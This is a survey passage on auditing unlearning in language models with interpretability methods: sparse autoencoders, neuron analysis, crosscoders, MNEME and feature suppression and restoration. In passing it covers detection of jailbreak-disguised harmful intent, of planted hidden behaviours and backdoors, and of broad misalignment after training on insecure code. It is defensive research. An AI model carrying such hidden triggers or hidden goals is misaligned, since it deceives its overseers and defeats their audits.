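In March 2025, Smith and colleagues tested whether SAEs could beat simpler methods at a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Some requests were disguised with jailbreaks that did not appear in the training data. An ordinary linear probe on the residual stream was almost perfect, even on these new jailbreaks. A probe on a single SAE feature couldn't fit its training examples. A probe on about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the residual-stream probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

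They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions. These probes did significantly worse on the new jailbreaks than probes on the real activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. This is the most worrying result for an unlearning audit, because if an SAE can drop information about harmful intent, it can also drop a fact that was supposed to be unlearned. The fact would then be missing from the feature list but still present in the model.

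The team gave SAE research a lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in it. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. SAEs at first looked promising for several tasks, such as finding misleading patterns in datasets, but simple methods achieved similar results.

Defenders of SAEs can reply that these tests favour probes, because the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. An auditor who wants to know what else unlearning damaged has no such labels. An SAE can point to changes the auditor hadn't thought to look for, as it did with the toxic persona in GPT-4o.

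Smith and colleagues, who are critical of SAEs, still expect them to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour, and used them to find formatting differences that would have spoiled their own dataset. They also cite Matryoshka SAEs, a variant that seems to reduce absorption substantially, as a sign that some of the faults can be fixed. Kantamneni and colleagues, who are also critical, say they cannot rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks. It makes sense to use an SAE to look for unexpected changes and a probe to test for a specific fact.

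### The case for using neurons instead

Some researchers now doubt that a separate dictionary is necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons with SAE features on a grammar task in which the model chooses the verb form that agrees with the subject. About 200 neurons accounted almost completely for Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour on this task, roughly as few units as SAE features required.

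Earlier studies examined the MLP's output, which sums the contributions of all its neurons, and this is partly why they favoured SAEs. Arora and colleagues instead examined each neuron's own activation, which reduced the number of units by a factor of about 100.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, took the argument further in late 2026. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, presented as a working hypothesis, argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and can study most neurons directly. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each token in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. A language model given a short description of a neuron could also predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier.

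These results make neurons attractive for audits. Analyzing neurons requires no extra training and leaves no reconstruction error, so an audit cannot miss a change because a dictionary lacks a direction for it. Shone and Dunlap's results on unlearned models, described in the previous section, are also more direct evidence about unlearning than any the frozen-dictionary audit has produced so far.

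The replies concern how far the findings extend. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only some of its MLP blocks, and the 92.2% figure leaves out one block that is always on. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons per token rose about twentyfold, so an auditor would have far more neurons to read in the largest model.

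testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the findings apply to models with unpublished architectures. The same post stresses that much depends on which prompts researchers choose. This is a particular problem for unlearning, where the important behaviour may appear only on forget-set text or under an unusual attack. SAE features have the same problem, since their labels also come from a chosen collection of texts.

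Neurons are also harder to compare before and after unlearning because unlearning can change a neuron's output vector. The same neuron may then add a different vector to the residual stream in the unlearned model, whereas a feature in a frozen dictionary keeps its direction. Neuron activations also don't reflect changes that unlearning makes to attention until those changes reach a later MLP. An SAE trained on the residual stream can detect them before then if its dictionary has a direction for them.

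## Training one sparse dictionary on both models

A frozen sparse autoencoder can miss changes that fall outside its dictionary, because it learned its features from the original model alone. A crosscoder learns one dictionary from the original and unlearned models together. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). One use is model diffing, which compares the internals of two related models to find what training changed.

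### How a crosscoder works

The auditor runs the same text through both models and records the residual stream at one layer. For each token, the crosscoder combines the two activations $h_o$ and $h_u$ into a single list of feature activations:

$$f_j = \text{ReLU}\left(e_j^{o}\cdot h_o + e_j^{u}\cdot h_u + b_j\right).$$

Every feature then has two decoder vectors, one for each model. Leaving out constant terms, the reconstructions are

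$$\hat{h}_o = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{o}, \qquad \hat{h}_u = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{u},$$

and training minimises

$$\|h_o - \hat{h}_o\|^2 + \|h_u - \hat{h}_u\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j f_j\left(\|d_j^{o}\| + \|d_j^{u}\|\right).$$

The last term is a sparsity penalty that grows with the length of both decoder vectors. If a feature doesn't help to reconstruct one of the models, its vector for that model only adds to the penalty, so training shrinks it towards zero. The relative length of the two vectors therefore indicates which model uses the feature:

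$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{u}\| - \|d_j^{o}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{u}\|, \|d_j^{o}\|)}\right).$$

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, treat values from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, and values below 0.1 or above 0.9 as exclusive to one model. Values in between suggest that training weakened or strengthened the feature. These are invented results for the audit of the novelist born in Lisbon:

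| Feature | Length, original | Length, unlearned | $\Delta_j$ | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelists | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 | Shared |
| Places in Portugal | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.20 | Weakened |
| Statements of not knowing | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.80 | Strengthened |
| This novelist's life | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | Original only |
| Noise on forget-set questions | 0 | 3.0 | 1 | Unlearned only |

In the three-number example, the frozen dictionary missed part of the shift of $(4, 0, 3)$, but a crosscoder can reconstruct the activations of both models exactly. It shares the frozen SAE's three features and adds a fourth, whose decoder vector is zero in the original model and $(4, 0, 3)$ in the unlearned one. The auditor would see the whole shift and that the two features for the years are intact, which points to suppression. If unlearning had instead turned the activations for both years into $(1, 0, 0)$, the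 features for the years would be exclusive to the original model.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it came from. The relative lengths formed three clear groups, with four to five thousand features exclusive to each model, but most of the exclusive features were hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that exclusive features tend to fire often and for several unrelated concepts.

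Comparing the lengths of a feature's two decoder vectors also doesn't show whether they point in the same direction. For a few thousand of the shared features in Claude, the two vectors were barely aligned or pointed in opposing directions, possibly because fine-tuning had put an old concept to a new use. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) therefore uses both length and angle to sort shared features into preserved, amplified, attenuated and redirected ones.

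### When a shared feature looks exclusive

Minder and colleagues describe two ways the sparsity penalty can make a feature look exclusive to one model when both models have it.

One error is complete shrinkage, in which the crosscoder drops a feature's weak contribution to one model entirely. Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length $c$ to a model's activation whenever it fires, and the crosscoder reproduces it with length $y$. The loss from this feature is $(c - y)^2 + \lambda y$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The loss is lowest at $y = c - \lambda/2$, or at zero if that is negative. Let $\lambda = 1$ and suppose unlearning weakened the contribution from 4 to 0.4. The crosscoder reproduces 3.5 in the original model and nothing in the unlearned one. The auditor would conclude that the feature was gone, although a tenth of it remains. This error is especially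 bad for unlearning because it makes suppression look like removal.

The other is latent decoupling, where the crosscoder splits one shared feature in two. A "Lisbon" feature with activation 2 and decoder vectors of length 1 in both models adds $2 \times (1 + 1) = 4$ to the penalty. Two features with the same direction, each exclusive to one model, add $2 \times (1 + 0) + 2 \times (0 + 1) = 4$. The loss is identical, so training does not favor the shared version, and the auditor might report that unlearning deleted one Lisbon feature and created another.

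Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of features that pointed in almost the same direction in a crosscoder trained on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each pair had one feature supposedly exclusive to the base model and one supposedly exclusive to the chat model. In about 60% of the pairs, the two features fired mainly in different contexts, so some pairs reflect a real difference in when the models use a concept.

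Their correction, latent scaling, tests a suspicious feature directly against each model's activations. For a feature that seems to exist only in the original model, the auditor would take its original decoder vector and find the multiple $\beta$ that fits best:

$$\beta_j^{M} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \left\|\beta f_j(x)\, d_j^{o} - h_M(x)\right\|^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{u}}{\beta_j^{o}},$$

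where $M$ is either model. If the concept is present at full strength in the original model every time the feature fires, but in the unlearned model only 30% of the time, $\nu_j$ is about 0.3. A value near 0 means that the feature really is exclusive, and a value near 1 means that both models have it. Repeating the fit on the reconstruction and on the reconstruction error separately shows which artefact is to blame: after shrinkage, the missing feature turns up in the error, and after decoupling it turns up in the reconstruction.

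Latent scaling detects the problem after training. The BatchTopK variant mostly prevents it by dropping the penalty. For a batch of $n$ inputs, it keeps the $nk$ largest values of $f_j(\|d_j^{o}\| + \|d_j^{u}\|)$ and sets the other feature activations to zero. Nothing then pushes a short decoder vector to zero, and splitting a feature in two uses up two of the limited places instead of one. Minder and colleagues compared the variants on five pairs of models, counting an exclusive feature as false if $\nu_j$ was above 0.6:

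| Fine-tuned model | Exclusive features, standard | False | Exclusive features, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

The figures cover features exclusive to the fine-tuned model. Minder and colleagues did little to explore the features exclusive to the earlier model, which matter most in an unlearning audit because they may represent the knowledge that was removed.

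In the last two rows, BatchTopK produced no false positives for the two narrower fine-tunes because it found no exclusive features at all. Unlearning is usually narrow too, so finding no exclusive features would be weak evidence that unlearning changed nothing.

Even a good crosscoder misses much of the difference between two models. Minder and colleagues added all the differences captured by the dictionary to the Gemma base model's activations and let the chat model finish the computation. This closed 59% of the gap to the chat model's normal predictions, while adding only the difference in reconstruction error closed slightly more. The dictionary did better on the first few tokens of a response, closing 78% of the gap.

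### Predicting side effects with MNEME

MNEME applies a BatchTopK crosscoder to unlearning. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, designed it to find abilities that unlearning or fine-tuning damaged by accident, without access to the data used for either. It has four steps:

1. Train a crosscoder at layer 14 on about 200 million tokens of general text, which gives roughly 100,000 features. The text comes from the Pile, a large mixed collection, or from real chatbot conversations.
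2. Use latent scaling to label each feature as amplified, suppressed or unchanged.
3. Have Llama 3.1 70B describe each feature from the texts that activate it most.
4. Have a language model reduce each description to a short category, such as "chemistry" or "law".

Kassem and colleagues tested this on three models that had unlearned WMDP material with RMU, the only unlearning method they tried. For this test they used decoder lengths instead of latent scaling, because the lengths already separated the features well. They matched MNEME's categories to MMLU subjects, then checked how many of the subjects the model had become worse at were among MNEME's predictions. As baselines, they chose subjects at random and asked GPT-4o to guess which subjects would suffer.

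| Model | MNEME | Random choice | GPT-4o's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 96% | 47% | 47% |
| Zephyr-7B | 88% | 47% | 41% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 92% | 47% | 45% |

The figures come from the study's chart, and its text gives 98% for Zephyr. MNEME clearly found more of the damaged subjects than either baseline, but the score, which Kassem and colleagues call accuracy, doesn't penalize false alarms, so a method that predicted damage to every subject would score 100%. Random choice scored 47% because it picked about half the subjects. If MNEME flagged 90% of all subjects, a random baseline that flagged as many would also have scored about 90%. Kassem and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for this test.

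MNEME may have flagged many subjects. A score of 88% requires at least eight damaged subjects, but only six of Zephyr's scores fell by more than three percentage points. The count must include smaller drops, such as the fall in high-school computer science from 59% to 56%. That is a difference of three answers on a 100-question test, which could easily be chance. No audit can reliably predict chance variation, so a high score on such subjects suggests that MNEME's predictions were very broad.

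Some of the damage was large. Llama 3 8B fell from 74.6% to 25.7% on professional medicine, about what guessing would give, and from 82% to 58% on medical genetics. Zephyr lost 21 points on computer security. An auditor could have found these drops by running MMLU, which takes far less work than training a crosscoder. MNEME would be more useful for finding damage that no existing benchmark covers, but this test could not measure that.

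MNEME did less well in some of its fine-tuning tests. For a model that became broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, MNEME found 68% of the harmful behaviours, compared with 50% for random choice. When ordinary instruction tuning weakened a model's safeguards, MNEME scored 93% and GPT-4o's guess scored 94%. Kassem and colleagues note that the method shows correlations and can't prove that a particular intervention caused a side effect.

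### What general text can miss

General text suits a search for side effects because it covers many subjects, but it is much less suitable for studying what happened to the forget set. If a topic accounts for one token in a million, a sample of 200 million tokens contains only 200 tokens about it, and a feature for that topic would barely lower the crosscoder's loss. TOFU's invented authors would not appear in the sample. Kassem and colleagues acknowledge that rare capabilities may require oversampling the relevant text.

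The choice of text matters even more when unlearning is meant to affect only certain inputs. RMU, for example, is meant to change activations only on hazardous text, so the two models should mostly agree on general text. An auditor who relies on general text could find damage in neighbouring subjects but miss the change that RMU was meant to make.

An auditor who knows the forget set can add it to the training text, but the shared feature activations can still hide a change limited to that set. Suppose a "Lisbon" feature fires on thousands of travel articles in both models, and unlearning stops it only on questions about the novelist. Its two decoder vectors will stay about the same length because they have to fit all the articles, so the feature will look shared even though it changed on those questions. Applying latent scaling to forget-set text alone would reveal the change, since $\beta$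 would then measure whether the unlearned model's activations contain the feature on that text.

### Variants for small changes

BatchTopK is biased towards shared features. If a shared feature lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model, its total benefit is 1.2, so it is chosen over an exclusive feature that lowers the loss by 1.0 in one model. A feature that captures a small but important change may therefore never be selected. Minder and colleagues tried letting each model select its features separately, but the additional exclusive features were mostly artefacts.

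Several 2026 variants tackle this problem. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a loss for the difference between the two models. They set aside 20% of the dictionary for shared features and allow only the remaining set $S$ to explain the difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\|(h_u - h_o) - \sum_{j \in S} f_j\left(d_j^{u} - d_j^{o}\right)\right\|^2.$$

In their experiments, $h_u$ came from a fine-tuned model, not an unlearned one. To make the differences easier to find, they had each model answer 100,000 general prompts, then ran both models on all the answers. Text that only one of the models would write tends to reveal what fine-tuning changed.

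Delta-Crosscoder found a feature that controlled the trained behaviour in all ten models tested. Each model had a known change, such as false beliefs about baking, a secret word or a preference for cats. A crosscoder that only set aside shared features succeeded in six, and ordinary BatchTopK in four or five (the study gives both figures). The results were similar without the fine-tuning data, which is encouraging for auditors who don't know the forget set.

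Kassem and colleagues also checked whether the method produces false differences. When they trained the dictionary on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one model's share of each feature's total decoder length stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal lengths. This check is useful but easy, because identical models have no differences to explain. Comparing the original model with a copy fine-tuned on harmless text would be a harder test and more relevant to an unlearning audit.

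The extra training may not always be worthwhile. The much simpler method described earlier, averaging activation differences over ordinary text, gave similar results in three of the four kinds of test and better results for the cat preference. An auditor who only wants to guess an unknown forget topic should probably try the averages first.

Other variants reserve some features for one model from the start. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses this "dedicated feature" design to compare unrelated models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The benefit for closely related models is less clear. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) compared 36 dedicated-feature crosscoders with 12 standard ones on a model trained to use software tools. The reserved features formed clearly separate groups, but both designs had the same reconstruction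 error. The difference between their effects on the base model was not statistically significant.

In the same experiment, replacing the base model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions raised the model's rate of correct tool use from 0% to 6.8%. The crosscoder calculates its feature activations from both models, so some of this ability may have come from the trained model. In an unlearning audit, a reconstruction could mislead auditors by carrying a forgotten answer from the original model into the unlearned one, as activation patching can.

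Two other designs model only the change. The difference SAE in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) takes $h_u - h_o$ as its only input, so shared features don't take up places in its dictionary. But in the three-number example it would find the shift $(4, 0, 3)$ without showing whether the unlearned model still distinguishes the two years, which an auditor needs to know. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) instead models how fine-tuning changed each layer's MLP computation. Every feature represents a change by construction, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on decoder lengths. This could suit unlearning methods that suppress answers through MLP neurons, but it would not directly describe changes to attention.

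### Choosing between a crosscoder and a frozen dictionary

Lindsey and colleagues suspect that crosscoders become the better choice as fine-tuning compute grows relative to pretraining compute. Most unlearning is a short training run, so by that rule a frozen SAE should be enough. But RMU can move activations a long way in a short run, so the fit of the frozen dictionary is a better guide than the length of training. If reconstruction error on forget-set text rises in the unlearned model but not in a control, the auditor has a good reason to train a crosscoder. If it doesn't rise, the frozen dictionary is the better choice because it needs less compute and shows separately when each model uses a feature, which a crosscoder's shared activations hide.

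Every pair of models needs its own crosscoder. An auditor comparing six unlearning methods can encode all six models with one frozen SAE, but would need to train six crosscoders and label the features of each, and those features might not match across crosscoders.

A crosscoder can have more than two decoders, so the auditor could train a single crosscoder on the original model and all six unlearned versions. On a benchmark such as TOFU, the auditor could usefully include the retain model as well. A feature found in the original and unlearned models but not in the retain model may represent residual knowledge, while one found only in the original may represent knowledge that unlearning removed. However, training takes more compute with each additional model, and adding a seventh unlearning method later would mean retraining the whole dictionary.

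## Switching features off and on to test what they carry

A feature that fires less after unlearning may have held the forgotten knowledge, or it may have fired alongside that knowledge without the model using the feature. To find out which, the auditor has to change the feature's activation and see how the output changes.

One test is to suppress the feature in the original model. If the model used it to recall the forgotten facts, performance should drop on the forget set but not on unrelated questions. The other test is to restore the feature in the unlearned model. If the answers return, and the restoration did not itself supply them, the unlearned model must still have contained everything else needed to produce them.

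### Adding and subtracting a feature

If feature $i$ has activation $z_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, the auditor sets it to a chosen value $c$ by computing

$$h' = h + (c - z_i)\,d_i$$

and letting the model continue from $h'$. Setting $c$ to 0 switches the feature off. Setting it to the feature's value in the original model restores it, and a negative $c$ pushes the activation the opposite way. To weaken a whole set $S$ of features, the auditor subtracts their contributions:

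$$h' = h - \alpha\sum_{i \in S} z_i\,d_i.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this removes exactly what the features added, and a larger $\alpha$ overshoots.

In the three-number example, the activation for 1948 was $(1, 2, 0)$, and a feature with direction $(0, 1, 0)$ fired at strength 2. Switching it off gives $(1, 0, 0)$, which no longer identifies the year. Setting it to −2 gives $(1, -2, 0)$, which is the activation for 1949. Setting a feature to a negative value can therefore introduce a wrong answer as well as remove the right one.

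Both formulas edit the real activation. The alternative is to edit the list of features and replace $h$ with the SAE's reconstruction, but that introduces the reconstruction error. When Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) tried this in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, performance on the retain set and on Wikipedia text fell before they had removed any features. Editing the real activation leaves the error part unchanged. However, *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) points out that changing the features cannot affect that part, so a fact stored there would remain whichever features were switched off.

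### Biology features in Gemma

Farrell, Lau and Conmy ran an early suppression test in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* while trying to build an unlearning method for two small Gemma models. They used WMDP's biology questions and, to exclude lucky guesses, kept only those that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. This left 172 of 1,273 questions for the older model.

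One feature in this model fired on text about natural selection, mutation and fitness. It was active on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, mostly on the correct option, A. With the feature set to zero, the model still gave A a probability above 99%. A began to lose probability to C when the feature was set between −10 and −15, and at about −20 the model gave C a probability above 99%. More negative values kept the answer at C but did more damage on ordinary text.

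The original model still answered the bat question correctly with this feature set to zero, and this result matters most for an audit. An auditor who found the feature inactive in an unlearned model that got the question wrong could easily blame the missing feature, even though removing it alone did not cause that error in the original model. Other features or later layers probably carried the same information, just as most of the facts that Shone and Dunlap studied depended on dozens of neurons or more.

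The success at −20 is harder to interpret, because a large push might disrupt the model whatever its direction. Farrell and colleagues checked this by using the biology features to determine when to intervene, but pushing along the directions of randomly chosen features. In Gemma 2, random directions reduced accuracy on the biology questions much less than the biology features' own directions did, and damaged ordinary text more, so the specific directions mattered. In the older Gemma model, random directions worked just as well. The biology features served only to detect biology text in that model, and almost any large push then spoiled the answer, which is close to how RMU works.

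Suppressing 10 to 20 features in Gemma 2 removed a large share of its correct answers. At a similar level of forgetting, suppression did more damage than RMU on unrelated multiple-choice questions but less on ordinary web text.

Later papers report better results. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* uses features to decide dynamically when to intervene, and *CRISP* (2026) makes the suppression persistent, so that someone with access to the weights cannot simply switch it off. Both methods improve control over a model, but an audit still needs to check what the original model loses without each feature.

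### A French feature that controls only output

In 2026, *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reported that suppressing one French-specific feature in Gemma 3 stopped the model from producing French. The model still understood French, however, and its MMLU score held up. The researchers conclude that such interventions change a model's output tendencies but not its knowledge.

An earlier experiment suggests the same. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) changed a single feature in one layer of two Gemma models and switched the language of their output in up to 90% of cases, while largely keeping the meaning. Features of this kind seem to select the output language rather than store the model's knowledge of it.

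Suppose a model has supposedly unlearned French. An auditor finds that its French feature is inactive and that it writes no French. The inactive feature could be the whole reason for the missing output, so the two findings may not be independent evidence that the model has lost the language. It might still read French perfectly well. An inactive feature is evidence only for the loss of abilities that the original model also loses when that feature is suppressed.

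The auditor therefore has to test more than one use of the knowledge. Asking where the invented novelist from Lisbon was born tests only whether the model will state the birthplace. The auditor could also ask the model to choose the true sentence from several, or to name the river that runs through the novelist's home town. If suppressing the Portugal feature in the original model affects only the answer to the direct question, the feature's absence from the unlearned model is weak evidence that the model has lost the fact.

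Languages may be an extreme case, since understanding a language and producing it are different skills. Knowledge of a single fact may not separate as easily. But one clear counterexample is enough reason not to assume by default that a missing feature means missing knowledge.

### Restoring features in image classifiers

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, based a full audit on restoration, using image classifiers rather than language models. Each classifier was a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a large image collection, then fine-tuned to sort pictures into ten classes. They tested twelve unlearning methods, each meant to make a classifier forget one class, either birds in the CIFAR-10 dataset or petrol pumps in ImageNette.

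They first looked for "expert" features, which fire on most images of the class and on few others. They scored each feature by F1, which combines precision (the share of images the feature fires on that belong to the class) and recall (the share of the class's images that the feature fires on). They kept 20 features for birds and 40 for petrol pumps. Switching these off in the original model cut accuracy on the class by 83 to 99 percentage points, depending on the layer, and changed accuracy on the other classes by less than one point. The biology feature in Gemma failed this test.

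For each image, they then moved the expert features in the unlearned model towards their values in the original:

$$\hat{z}_j = z_{u,j} + \alpha\,(z_{o,j} - z_{u,j}).$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the feature would return to its original value. Jang and colleagues used $\alpha = 10$, so a feature that had fallen from 2 to 0.5 would rise to $0.5 + 10 \times 1.5 = 15.5$, nearly eight times its strength before unlearning.

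These are the results for six of the twelve methods:

| Method | Birds, unlearned | Birds, restored at layer 8 | Birds, restored at layer 10 | Pumps, unlearned | Pumps, restored at layer 8 | Pumps, restored at layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from the pretrained model | 0% | 95.7% | 99.4% | 0% | 43.4% | 99.0% |
| RandomLabel | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 4.3% | 99.8% |
| L1-Sparse | 0% | 97.6% | 99.4% | 0% | 84.7% | 96.9% |
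| Bad-T | 9.5% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.2% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| CF-K | 12.2% | 0.1% | 27.2% | 0.7% | 0% | 0.2% |
| EU-K | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Restoration at layer 10 raised accuracy above 80% on both datasets for eight of the twelve methods, including retraining. Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods only suppress the class, and that even retraining doesn't fully delete it because features from pretraining persist.

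The retrained model is the closest in the experiment to a retain model. It never saw an image labelled "bird" during fine-tuning, so it could not learn which of its ten outputs stands for birds. Pretraining may well have given it bird features, but not the link from those features to that output. Yet after the push, it chose that output for 99.4% of bird images. One possible explanation is that fine-tuning only lowered the bird output's score on images of the nine other classes, so an activation far from all nine could leave that output with the highest score. The push might therefore produce "bird" even in a model that has no such link to restore.

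If so, a restored accuracy near 100% doesn't mean that unlearning failed. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the term "unlearning", recommends judging a method by its distance from a reference model trained without the data. By that standard, for petrol pumps at layer 8, RandomLabel did no worse than retraining (4.3% restored accuracy against 43.4%), while L1-Sparse left clearly more to restore (84.7%).

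The perfect result for EU-K is doubtful for the opposite reason. This method normally resets and retrains only the last layers and freezes the earlier ones. If layers 8 to 10 were frozen, their activations would be the same before and after unlearning, so the difference $z_{o,j} - z_{u,j}$ would be zero and the restoration would add nothing. The score would be 0% even though every bird feature was intact. Jang and colleagues do not state how many layers they reset, so their conclusion that EU-K deletes knowledge effectively needs a direct check of whether the expert features still fire.

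As in activation patching, the restored values come from the original model, so the original model may be what recognises the bird. Adding the same amount to the features for every image would avoid this problem, because the unlearned model would then have to tell birds from other images by itself.

### What carries over to language models

The procedure carries over well to language models. An auditor chooses features, suppresses them to confirm that the original model depends on them, then restores them layer by layer and compares the results with those of a retain model. The percentages do not carry over. In the image classifier, 20 features accounted for nearly all of the ability to name birds, but a fact is much narrower than an image class, and setting a relevant feature to zero in Gemma had no effect.

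A language model's output also differs from that of a classifier that can give only ten answers. Strengthening bird features in such a classifier is close to giving it the answer. Strengthening a "Lisbon" feature could likewise make a language model write "Lisbon", but that would not show that the model connects the city with the novelist.

Unlike WMDP, TOFU tests facts that pretraining cannot have taught the retain model, because its authors are invented. A restored fact about one of them would therefore be stronger evidence than a restored bird.

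A language-model experiment in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* avoids supplying the answer. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B to say "I don't know" about a few TOFU authors. To find the direction of suppression, they took a second copy of the fine-tuned model and made it unlearn a different group of authors. The average change in activations on English questions about that second group gave a unit vector $g$ for each layer. They then subtracted it from the first unlearned model's activations:

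$$h' = h - \alpha\,\|h\|\,g.$$

The vector came from questions about other people, so it could not contain the forgotten facts. Subtracting it in three neighbouring layers recovered about half of the lost performance in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. This also recovered some answers in Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, though the vector came only from English questions. Random vectors of the same length gave much smaller and less consistent gains.

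This is stronger evidence of suppression than the classifier results, although the vector is a general direction rather than an SAE feature. The recovery figures are upper limits, because the researchers chose $\alpha$ and the number of layers by their effect on the forget set. The push was also large, at half the length of the activation with $\alpha = 0.5$, the setting for English and Chinese.

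A failure to restore knowledge is much weaker evidence than a success. *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes steering experiments on two unlearned models. In Zephyr with RMU, steering turned nonsense into coherent answers about biology and cybersecurity. It was less successful in "Who's Harry Potter", even though probes had found signs of the original knowledge in that model. Steering brought back some references to the books, but the model kept its false replacements and attributed the spider Aragog to a "Harry Huggins" story. Training on altered text had taught it wrong answers, and removing a block on the original knowledge does not remove those.

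### Features in a diffusion language model

A diffusion language model fills in masked words over several rounds, called denoising stages. In November 2026, Seo and Kim tested whether SAE features could make unlearning more precise in one such model, LLaDA-8B-Instruct. The unlearning targeted WMDP's cybersecurity questions.

At each of three layers, they chose the 64 features whose activations were most elevated on cybersecurity text. They then trained a small set of added weights to shrink the part of the model's activations that lay along those features' directions, with extra terms to protect its general knowledge. For comparison, they did the same with 64 random directions and with 64 random features from the same dictionary:

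| Suppressed directions | WMDP-cyber accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 64.6% |
| Random directions | 32.4% | 62.2% |
| Random SAE features | 30.2% | 61.7% |
| Selected SAE features | 26.8% | 60.3% |

The selected features had the largest effect, so they influenced the model's behaviour. But random directions alone produced two-thirds of the fall in cybersecurity accuracy, and the selected features also caused the largest loss of general knowledge. When Seo and Kim compared two settings with almost the same MMLU score, the selected features produced only 1.2 points more forgetting, and the confidence interval included zero.

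The accuracy figures also understate the damage to the model. When asked to write out its answers, the model returned nothing for 91% of 100 cybersecurity questions with the selected features suppressed, and for 90% with random directions suppressed instead. The multiple-choice test still produced a score because it scores the most probable of the four answer letters, even when all four are very improbable. The median combined probability of the four letters had fallen from 98% to 0.2%.

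Part of the explanation is that a feature differs from its direction. In the three-number example, the 1948 feature fires only for 1948, but erasing everything along its direction also turns $(1, -2, 0)$ into $(1, 0, 0)$, which destroys 1949. Seo and Kim found the same mismatch in LLaDA. At the early and middle stages, the selected features were more active on cybersecurity text, yet ordinary text had more of its activation along their directions. An auditor who subtracts only $z_i d_i$ avoids this error, because there is nothing to subtract when the feature is not firing.

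The features most associated with cybersecurity also changed as the model generated the text. Early and late selections overlapped by only 0.14 to 0.26, compared with about 0.5 for repeated selections at the same stage. Suppressing each stage's own features lowered cybersecurity accuracy to 40.9%, against 42.0% with one shared set, but it also reduced general knowledge somewhat, and the confidence interval for the improvement just included zero. Deliberately assigning the features to the wrong stages gave 41.6%, which was not clearly different either. In a further experiment with three training runs per method, the shared set did slightly better than the stage-specific ones.

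The text changes from stage to stage as words replace masks, and that alone could activate different features. The shift in features therefore doesn't prove that knowledge moves around inside the model. Because a feature missing at one stage may be active at another, an auditor has to check every stage.

### Features shared between forget targets

Suppression tests on individual people are also difficult because ordinary SAE features are rarely specific to one person. On TOFU, Zehavi and colleagues divided a feature's average activation on one author by its average on other text. For an ordinary SAE, the five best features per author scored only about 1.9. This is probably because the SAE is trained to reproduce large variations in the activations, and the variations that distinguish one author are small. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the three main directions of general text had about 329 times as much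 variance as the three main directions left in forget-set text after the general ones were removed.

SCALPEL, the paper's own version, adds a training term that makes different wordings of the facts about one author activate similar features, while pushing those features away from the retain set. This raised the score to 24.5. Subtracting the selected features gave a trade-off between forgetting and usefulness competitive with those of RMU and gradient difference.

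Zehavi and colleagues reported in September 2026 that the same features were selected for several of the ten forgotten authors. Five features per author could have given 50 distinct features, but there were far fewer. The training may have encouraged this overlap, because it separated forgotten authors from retained text but not from each other. Some shared features might therefore represent something like "an author on the forget list" rather than facts about any author's life.

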